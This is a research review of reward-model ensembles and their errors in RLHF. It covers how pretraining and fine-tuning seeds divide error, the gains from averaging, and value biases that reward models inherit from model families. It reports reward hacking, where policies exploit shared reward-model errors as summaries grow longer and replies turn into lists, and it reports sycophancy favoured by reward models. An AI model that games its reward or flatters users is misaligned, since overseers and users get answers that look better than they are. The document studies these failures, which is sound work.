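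They suspected that the members were too alike because all of them came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the checkpoint, but staying close also limits how much the members can differ. In the error formula's terms, disagreement within their ensemble could reveal run error but not checkpoint error or common error.

They did not test this explanation with a second pretrained model, and they point out another possibility, that random choice may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as summarisation. A low correlation between disagreement and error is also weaker evidence against the ensemble than it looks. If disagreement gave the exact standard deviation of the error on each comparison, and this standard deviation typically lay within a factor of 1.5 of its median, the correlation would still be only about 0.36. This is because the actual error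 on any one comparison can be much smaller or larger than its standard deviation. If the model used as ground truth came from the same checkpoint as the ensemble, both would share any error inherited from that checkpoint, so it would not be counted as error.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues ran the missing comparison between reward models with the same and with different pretraining seeds, using 25 T5 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. Five models that share a pretraining seed and differ only in fine-tuning seed form a fine-tune ensemble, and five with different pretraining seeds form a pretrain ensemble.

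Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. The third task was factual consistency. Its models learned from labelled examples to judge whether one text follows from another, so they were not reward models in the usual sense. Their score measured whether a news summary followed from its article.

The table gives the mean accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data, with the standard deviation between models.

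| Task | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 71.4% ± 0.8 |
| Assistant replies | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |
| Factual consistency | 86.7% ± 0.9 | 88.3% ± 1.2 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

Models of the same size had nearly equal held-out accuracy, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs had on MNLI, so accuracy gave a developer little reason to choose one of the 25 over another.

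### Rescoring the winner

Eisenstein and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of n answers and had the other models score its choice. With the largest models, a randomly drawn Reddit summary scored 0.67 on average. The model that picked the best of 64 summaries scored it 2.88, other models from the same checkpoint scored it 2.63, and models from other checkpoints scored it 2.35.

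The error formula explains these drops. The winning summary's score is partly due to the picking model's run error, which no other model repeats, so a second model from the same checkpoint scores the summary 0.25 points lower. A model from another checkpoint doesn't repeat the checkpoint error either, so its score is another 0.28 points lower. If scores are normally distributed and the parts of the error are independent, each drop is proportional to the variance of the part that causes it. The last column gives the resulting estimate of how much of the variance not shared by all models comes from the checkpoint.

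| Task and model size | Score from the model that picked | Same checkpoint | Different checkpoint | Checkpoint's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (best of 64), 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |
| Replies (best of 32), 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 64% |
| Replies, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 52% |
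| Replies, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 41% |

The checkpoint's share of the variance is larger than the roughly one third that Sellam and colleagues' BERT models imply for MNLI, although the tasks and measures differ. Gleave and Irving's suspicion therefore looks reasonable. An ensemble of these reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint would miss between 41% and 73% of the variance that would show up as disagreement in a fuller set of models.

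The checkpoint's share of the drop falls as models grow, but this is not good evidence that larger checkpoints are becoming interchangeable, because the drop due to run error rose with every increase in size on both tasks. The drop due to the checkpoint shrank steadily for replies, but for summaries it was larger at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million.

Reward models from the same checkpoint also agree more often on the best answer. The smallest ones picked the same summary out of 64 in 59% of cases, compared with 30% for models from different checkpoints. At the largest size, the figures were 43% and 26%. Two models choosing at random would agree 1.6% of the time.

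By the same calculation, 74% to 81% of the variance in score between answers to one prompt is common to all the models, whatever their seeds. This shared variance includes the real differences in quality that a reward model should detect, but also the error the models have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot separate the two. Adding any property of an answer to its true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can show which division into quality and error is right.

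Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models agreed during RLHF on the summarisation task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the language model and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small. Reward models from different pretrained checkpoints agreed less throughout than those from the same checkpoint. Underspecification was therefore greatest on the summaries that the language model learned to write from the reward models' scores.

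### What averaging gained

If much of the error that models don't share comes from the checkpoint, averaging models from different checkpoints should help more than averaging models from one. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with a larger T5 reward model as the evaluator. Each ensemble here uses the mean score of its five members to select the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies, as before. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator scored the selected answer above one from the original language model.

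| Task and model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble | Ratio of gains, predicted | Ratio of gains, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
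| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row. The last two columns test the error formula by comparing the predicted and observed ratios of the gain from a pretrain ensemble to the gain from a fine-tune ensemble. Averaging five models removes four fifths of the variance due to run error in a fine-tune ensemble, and four fifths of the variance due to run and checkpoint error together in a pretrain ensemble. The prediction uses the variances estimated from the rescoring test, and the observed ratio uses gains in the evaluator's average score. The two ratios are close, even though the evaluator was not used in the rescoring test. For best-of-n, then, treating run error and checkpoint error as independent parts that averaging shrinks seems to be a good approximation.

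In RLHF, the type of ensemble mattered most when the penalty λ was small. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task and λ = 0.3, the evaluator's average score was 0.64 for a language model trained on a single reward model, 0.67 with a fine-tune ensemble and 0.68 with a pretrain ensemble. At λ = 0.05, the scores were 1.03, 1.50 and 1.75. At λ = 0.025, they were −0.35, 0.04 and 1.22. Lowering the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 made the answers worse in all three cases, which is reward hacking, but the score fell least with the pretrain ensemble. By the T5 evaluator's scores, language models trained on pretrain ensembles got worse in this way only when the ensembles used the smallest reward models.

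This evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to assess, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, to compare answers. These comparisons also favoured ensembles over single models. In best-of-n selection, the advantage of pretrain ensembles over fine-tune ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies. The PaLM 2 comparisons also showed more reward hacking in RLHF than the T5 evaluator had.

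Afrin and Shihab show that subtracting an outside judge's scores can also make the ensemble's common error look larger than it is, if the judge makes independent errors. The disagreement between members doesn't change. The two authors suggest using two judges whose errors have different origins, such as an exact checker and a separate reward model, so that the judges' errors cancel out of the estimate on average.

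On factual consistency, ensembles helped only a little, and those with the same pretraining seed hardly differed from those with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Mistakes that survived a new pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues examined text from language models trained with RLHF against either pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models or individual members of those ensembles. They identified five changes in the text that the ensembles had not prevented.

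| Task | Change during RLHF | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Share of replies laid out as lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Longest passage copied from the post doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| Factual consistency | Summaries became shorter | No preference data |
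| Factual consistency | Fewer summaries contained numbers | No preference data |

They attribute these failures to how the models extrapolate. Ensemble members tend to disagree about inputs near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. Far from the data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and reinforcement learning moves the language model's answers into that region. In the error formula, the common error b becomes large far from the preference data without a matching increase in the checkpoint and run errors that would produce disagreement.

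That account fits the contrast between best-of-n, which samples answers from the original language model, and RLHF, which fine-tunes the model that produces them. But it describes where the shared error is large without explaining why all the models err in the same direction. The causes probably differ between the five cases.

The preference labels are a likely cause of the bias toward length and copying. People preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more, so any model fitted to their choices would tend to reward both. The models then applied this preference to summaries far longer than those the annotators had judged. This is close to what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, and a new pretraining seed probably would not remove it.

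The summaries may lack numbers even though the reward models predict the labels with little error. A summary with no figures makes fewer claims that the article could contradict, so a model trained to detect contradictions is often right to score it highly. The fault lies in using consistency alone as the reward, since a good summary should also be informative. Every checkpoint trained on that objective would have the same fault, which would explain why pretrain ensembles were no better than fine-tune ensembles on this task.

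Lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. But a very small error in the score would be enough, because such errors have an exponential effect in RLHF. Eisenstein and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in this test. If 8% of the language model's replies were lists before training, scoring lists only 0.12 points higher would raise their share to 50% in the ideal solution. That is about a sixth of the standard deviation of scores for different replies to one prompt, which the best-of-32 results imply was about 0.76. A bias this small would have little effect on held-out accuracy.

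Also, the preference for lists may not have been entirely an error common to all five members. Eisenstein and colleagues report the figure of about 50% for three of the members and for the ensemble. If the other two had a weaker preference, part of the effect was checkpoint or run error that averaging did not cancel. Suppose three members each gave lists an extra 0.2 points and the other two gave them no extra points. The mean advantage would be 0.12 points, just enough in the calculation above. Taking the lowest of the five scores would remove the advantage in this example, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that this rule generally did worse than the mean.

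Adding more pretraining seeds would not solve the problem either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training against it converges on the language model that is best according to the members' average reward. If the members share a bias, the average has it too, and the language model learns it more reliably as members are added.

The five pretraining runs used the same architecture and corpus, so the experiment cannot show whether changing either would have removed these failures. Testing this would require reward models from different model families.

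Eisenstein and colleagues describe their results as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, who had found that ensembles worked well against reward hacking. Coste and colleagues used labels from a larger reward model instead of human choices. They also compared only ensembles whose members were fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint, so they could not measure how much of the error came from that checkpoint.

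### Ten heads on one frozen network

Pretraining a model five times takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has instead used ensembles whose members have more in common. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the weights of several reward models to produce a single one. This works only because the runs share a pretrained model and therefore stay in the same loss basin.

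Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built an ensemble of ten reward models that shared everything except the last layer. They started from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned the whole network with one scalar head on about 50,000 preference pairs. They stopped early, when the loss reached 0.3. They then froze everything below the head, added nine new heads, and trained all ten for another half pass through the data. Each head has 2,048 weights, so this last stage adjusted only 20,480 weights.

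The heads gave quite different scores to the same answer. The table shows the average variance of their scores on the four parts of RewardBench, where scores ran from 1 to 20. The figures come from a related paper, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), whose text includes later revisions.

| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the preferred answer's score | Variance of the gap between preferred and rejected |
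|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale. But the ranking of two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. If the two scores varied independently across heads, the variance of the gap would be about twice the variance of a single score. The actual variance of the gap was 28% of that for chat and 1% for reasoning, so most of the variance in scores came from some heads scoring both answers higher than other heads did.

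The quality and tone example suggests a reason. The hidden states of two answers to one prompt have much in common, and the shared part cancels when training compares them. Each head keeps its random starting weight on that part, so its scores for both answers shift up or down together. The small variance for reasoning may mean only that the network represents the two answers in similar ways, so it doesn't show that the heads prefer the right one.

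Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small amount of preference data and to randomness in training. But their training had little of the usual randomness, because one combined loss trained all ten heads on the same examples, on top of a fixed network. The heads differed mainly in their starting weights, partly because one had already trained along with the network.

An ensemble of this kind can reveal even less than an ordinary fine-tune ensemble, because its members share both the checkpoint's errors and whatever the network learned in its one run of preference training. If that run picked up a bad shortcut, the shortcut counts as run error in the formula, but it appears in the features that all ten heads use. Disagreement between heads reflects only differences in how they use those features.

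Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless found the heads' disagreement useful. They trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning 80 times with an ordinary penalty for moving away from the starting model, and 80 times with that penalty multiplied by the variance of the heads' scores. A larger reward model based on Llama 3 scored 29% of the ordinary runs below the starting model, but only 5% of the variance-weighted runs. The average scores of the two groups were not significantly different. The improvement may not be due to the heads' disagreement on particular answers, because the variances were mostly above 3, which also made the penalty several times stronger overall. A fairer test would compare the variance-weighted penalty with a fixed penalty of the same average strength.

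### Later experiments with pretraining seeds

A limited search found no experiment since 2023 that varies the pretraining seed of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore seem to have made the only direct measurement of how much checkpoint error a new seed produces, using one model family with at most 3 billion parameters. They released all 15 pretrained models, so other researchers could repeat the test with new preference data without paying for pretraining.

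*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that model size and initialization affected performance most. This is consistent with the starting model having a large effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining seed.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) has the closest experimental design, though it did not use reward models. It pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seeds and fine-tuned each on the same task. Most fitted the task on in-distribution data, but only 15 generalised well out of distribution. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included only two of those 15, about as many as a random choice would.

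To compare the two kinds of seed, it then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with the data in a different order each time. Models that had generalised clearly well or clearly badly did so again regardless of data order. Only models near the boundary between good and bad generalisation varied much from run to run.

The pretraining seed mattered more there than in most of the BERT experiments, where fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint accounted for most of the variation, and more than in the largest T5 reward models, where checkpoint and run error were of similar size. The checkpoint's share of the variation evidently depends on the task and the model, so a figure from one experiment is a poor guide to another. The lottery result is discouraging for a developer with a single downloaded checkpoint, because repeated fine-tuning would usually reproduce the same behaviour,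 and neither pretraining loss nor in-distribution accuracy would show whether that behaviour was unusually bad.

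## Value biases that reward models take from their model family, 2025 and 2026

Every developer chooses a model family, such as Llama or Gemma, though few choose a pretraining seed. Families differ in more than their seeds, including in their tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), so their reward models could differ more than the T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared. Researchers have looked for such differences in how reward models score words that express values.

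### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2. The scores give a complete ranking of one-token answers that doesn't depend on what a language model happens to write.

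The researchers applied the method to ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had used the same preference data to make both a Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama-based model with 3 billion. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, with "wonder" and "hope" not far behind. The Llama-based model put three forms of "freedom" first and "LOVE" fourth. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

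To compare whole rankings, they used Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then tested what made some pairs of reward models more alike than others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, reports that whether two reward models had the same base model accounts, on its own, for 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were (R² = 0.27).

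The base model may account for much less than 27%. Reward models also tended to produce similar rankings if they had the same developer, a similar number of parameters or nearby places on the RewardBench leaderboard. With all four factors in one regression, leaderboard position explained nearly everything, and the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the 5% level (p < 0.10). A stepwise regression kept leaderboard position and the base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05 respectively.

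Ten models are too few to separate these factors. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion or ranked higher than tenth.

### Words of agency and communion

The 2026 study replaced single examples with lists of words that psychologists had compiled and validated. The lists covered agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Christian and colleagues scored these words with the same ten reward models, using 27 prompts that asked for the best thing and 27 that asked for the worst. They compared the words' ranks within each model, so differences in the models' overall score levels did not affect the results.

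When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.40 to 0.43, so the families overlap a great deal. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a value drawn from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

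The difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most in RLHF.

| Average number among the ten highest-scoring tokens | Communion words | Agency words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based reward models | 5 | 0 |
| Llama-based reward models | 3.67 | 2.33 |

Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten. They favour agency only in comparison with Gemma.

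The reversal on "worst" prompts matters because reward models also tend to score common words higher. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found this tendency in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for "worst thing", after allowing for how positive or negative each word was. If "freedom" ranked high in Llama-based models only because Llama's pretraining text used the word often, it should rank high for both prompts.

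A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less convincing results. On "best" prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on "worst" prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with the words themselves than with any judgement of what is good.

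### The same split before reward training

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they came from should show it too. Christian and colleagues checked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the log probability that each model gave to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions, the usual starting point for a reward model, showed the same split between agency and communion and the same reversal on "worst" prompts. The pretrained versions did too, so the difference predates instruction tuning.

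The test has 208 degrees of freedom, consistent with 216 data points (54 prompts, two word lists and two models) minus eight estimated averages. It is good evidence that the split doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt, but it included only one model from each family.

To compare more models, they used an implicit reward, which comes from taking the formula for the ideal solution to RLHF, with its penalty λ, and solving it for the score. If π₁ is the language model before training and π₂ the one after it, the score that would turn one into the other is

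r(y) = λ[log π₂(y) − log π₁(y)] + a constant for the prompt.

The formula works for any two language models with the same tokens, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and tokens score high if Llama makes them more likely than Gemma does.

Used as it stands, the formula gives the most extreme scores to junk. Suppose Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million. The difference in logs is 9.2. A real word that Gemma would answer 4% of the time and Llama 40% of the time has a difference of only 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

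½(p + q)(log q − log p).

After weighting, the real word scores 0.51 and the junk token scores less than a ten-millionth. The weighted score measures how much each token contributes to the visible difference between Gemma's and Llama's answers. It is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

They tested eight such formulas on a copy of Gemma they had trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The weighted formula was one of the two that found the most of those words when the prompt was formatted differently than in training. They chose it because swapping the two models changes only the sign of the score.

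Of the 85,517 tokens compared between the two small models, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of an instruction-trained Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one pretraining seed. But models in one family are not independent, since developers train them on overlapping data and sometimes train small models to imitate large ones.

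The gap between the two words grew with model size, and Christian and colleagues suggest that the underlying effect does too. The scores for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with those for the three Gemma models, are also consistent with another explanation.

| Gemma model | Score of "Freedom" | Score of "Love" | Next-lowest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.50 | −0.39 | "Hope", −0.05 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 | "Life", −0.007 |
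| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 | "As", −0.0003 |

In the smallest Gemma model, some of the probability that Llama gave to other words went to "Hope" and "Life" as well as "Love". In the largest, almost all of it went to "Love". The gap may grow with model size only because larger models concentrate their probability on a single word, which produces larger scores under the weighted formula.

### Training reward models on identical data

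The ten public reward models differed in size, developer and data. To remove those differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. They used LoRA, made two passes through the data and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They later added Qwen2.5-3B. The table also includes reward models that Yang and others trained in 2024 by a different method.

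| Preference pairs | Base models compared | Gap in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000 (Unified Feedback) | Llama and Gemma | Remained |
| 77,000 (Skywork) | Llama and Gemma | Narrowed early, then levelled off |
| 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Llama and Gemma | Mostly gone |
| 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Qwen with Llama or Gemma | Remained |
| 632,000 from several sources, then Skywork | Llama and Gemma, regularised | Remained |

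In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. While it narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its ranking of "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data evidently pulled both models towards a common ranking, but neither reached it.

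These results suggest that it takes roughly 100,000 preference pairs to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, but that figure is unlikely to hold for other data or training methods. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for longer. The Skywork runs further complicate this estimate. They had seen only about 51,000 pairs a third of the way through training, and the new pairs after that did not narrow the gap. If the learning rate fell during each run, as is common, late examples would have had little effect regardless of their content.

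Qwen is a clear exception to the figure. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the others did not shrink during the Skywork run and may even have grown. This result calls for some caution, because the model's preference for communion on the word list did not put communion words at the top of its full ranking. Its five highest-ranked tokens at the end of training included "Create", "Learning" and a fragment of "merchantability", a word from software licences.

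The models trained on 632,000 pairs kept the language model's original output layer and added a penalty that preserves the network's ability to generate text. That penalty would probably preserve the base model's leanings too. Yang's group also made the "love" and "freedom" reward models of the 2025 study, so the contrast between them may be partly due to the method. The effect of the penalty remains unknown without a similar pair of models trained on the same data with no penalty.

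The controlled runs have two other limitations. They used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, and training every weight might move a reward model further from its base. Christian and colleagues also fixed the fine-tuning seed, so they could not measure how much the gap varies between runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the result repeated across several datasets, but the runs do not provide shares of variance as the T5 experiment did.

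### Why ordinary preference data change values slowly

A preference pair can change how a reward model weighs agency against communion only if the two answers differ in how much of each they express, as with tone in the quality and tone example.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets express nearly the same values. They trained Llama and Qwen language models and measured whether the models' answers to 550 questions took a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on topics such as immigration. Supervised training on example conversations changed these stances quickly, in one case raising the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on a standard preference dataset usually had a smaller effect, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.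 Preference training could change the models' stances when the researchers built preference pairs whose answers differed clearly in values.

If reward models behave the same way, the number of preference pairs that contrast agency with communion matters more than the total number of pairs. A small set of these pairs might offset a base model's bias more efficiently than 100,000 ordinary pairs. Christian and colleagues leave such remedies to future work.

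The results from *Value Drifts* also suggest that instruction training is another source of family differences. Most reward models start from an instruction-trained model, so they inherit the effects of both pretraining and instruction training. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already show the split, so instruction training did not create it, but could have enlarged or reduced it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* separated the two sources for cognitive biases by training different pretrained models on the same instruction sets and checking whether a bias depended on the model or the instructions. The same design would work for the values of reward models.

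### Preference training in other model families

No independent group seems to have repeated the agency and communion tests. The nearest thing to a check is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* by Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), but they studied language models, not reward models. In their scenarios, someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake that deserves one star, and the model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". They used the choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to giving information, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

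Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two preference datasets with two methods, in eight combinations. Across the datasets and methods, Qwen put more weight on information and less on how the speaker comes across than Llama did. These priorities changed mostly in the first quarter of training, and the two families did not converge. Christian and colleagues saw a similar pattern over training in their Skywork runs.

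With PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, all four combinations did converge on one measure, the balance between information and kindness that the speaker tries to project. They ended near 0.7 on a scale where 1 is all information. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, Qwen ended close to 1 while Llama kept more of a balance. The two families may have converged under PPO because all the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM is based on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models in the token search, so a reward model might pass some of its own family's values to a language model from another family. Murthy and colleagues did not test this, and they trained for only one pass through the data.

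Training on a balanced set of preferences does not always remove a language model's existing bias. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised training on survey answers to give eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings. More supervised training on a roughly even mix of Democratic and Republican answers restored balance in every copy. DPO on an even mix left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced.

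This resistance is partly built into DPO and need not apply to reward models. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it scores each answer by how much its probability has changed from the starting model. If the labels are split evenly between two answers, the loss is lowest when their scores are equal, as they are before training. An ordinary reward model puts its own scores into the formula, so the same even split pushes those scores together and removes the bias. But an unbiased reward model wouldn't correct a biased language model either, because giving two answers the same score doesn't push RLHF to change the odds between them.

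### One-word answers and the question of error

In practice, reward models mostly score paragraphs, and nobody has shown that agency and communion affect those scores as much as they affect scores for single-token answers. In 2025, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and again found words like "LIFE" and "LOVE". But they ran the two- and three-token searches only on the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters, so these searches don't compare families. There is little evidence from complete answers, though Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, cite a finding that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher. Christian and colleagues expect the biases to reach language models trained on these scores, but did not train any to test this.

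Values measured with one kind of question may also not carry over to another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and found that different tests of the same bias disagreed. Of the five models they studied closely, the one with the cleanest results on one dataset had the strongest gender stereotypes on another. Prompt wording could also change a result dramatically. A 70-billion-parameter model preferred the morally acceptable action in 39.4% of pairs with their standard prompt, and in 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction. The 54 prompts in the agency and communion study are all close variations on two questions, so they do little to rule out this problem.

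It is also unclear when a difference in values is an error. People can reasonably disagree about whether love or freedom matters more, so there may be no correct score for "love" or "freedom". If each word does have a correct score, two families that rank them in opposite orders cannot both be right, and at least one has a checkpoint error. Even if there are no correct scores, a developer has reason to care, because the choice of base model then determines a ranking that should have come from the preference data.

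Good human rankings to compare reward models against are scarce. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. Kendall's τ averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the site's ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models, which means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order in the first case and about 78% in the second. For example, the site's users ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures along with the names. Even so, much of the difference between the reward models and the users seems to be common to both model families.

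## Shared failures that a change of pretrained model does not remove

The split between agency and communion differs between model families, so a developer could avoid one side of it by choosing another base model. Other failures appear in reward models of every family. In the T5 experiment, summaries doubled in length during RLHF even when the reward models came from five different pretraining runs. Such failures may come from the preference data, or any large language model trained on web text may have them. Either way, they are part of the error that all the reward models share, so a new checkpoint would not remove them.

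### What the labels teach

Evidence that preference labels favor longer answers and agreement with the user dates from 2023. Singhal and others showed that RLHF on open preference datasets makes answers longer, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Sharma and others found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. According to Fein and colleagues, the same study showed that reward models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones. Agreeing at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

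Even careful annotators can teach a reward model to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with the user. Longer answers often contain more useful material, and users are often right, so both features are some evidence of quality.

Replacing human annotators with a language model does not solve the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices, which had a coefficient for each criterion in a rubric, gave sycophancy a positive coefficient. This reward model was not a fine-tuned checkpoint, so the bias came from Gemma's choices or from errors in the rubric scores. Any bias in Gemma's choices may have started in its own pretraining.

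### Five reward models from three families

Fein and colleagues measured several biases in five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline but start from different base models. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), starts from the same Llama base as one of the Skywork models but was trained differently. The fifth is older and uses DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

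For the length test, they gave the models maths problems, each with a wrong solution and two correct ones, one about 171 words long and the other about 477. An unbiased model would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often at either length. For sycophancy, they took questions that a reward model had got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. They also put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, and changed the order of the possible answers in the prompt.

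| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | AllenAI, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the correct solution is long | +34 points | −12 | −14 | −8 | −25 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | 9 points | 31 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Agreement with the user's wrong suggestion | 63% | 43% | 24% | 31% | 58% |
| Accuracy gap between first and last position (maths) | 37 points | 4 | 8 | 24 | 18 |

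Reward models from all three families penalise answers that sound unsure and favour answers that agree with the user. All three families also show position bias, but DeBERTa favours the last answer listed, while the others generally favour the first. Only DeBERTa favours long solutions here; the four newer models penalise them.

The reversal on length is good evidence that training data can control this bias. The developers of the newer models curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. Both Llama and Qwen models ended up with the new bias. All three Skywork models still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers when the researchers compared 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday prompts, so the new bias isn't a general dislike of length.

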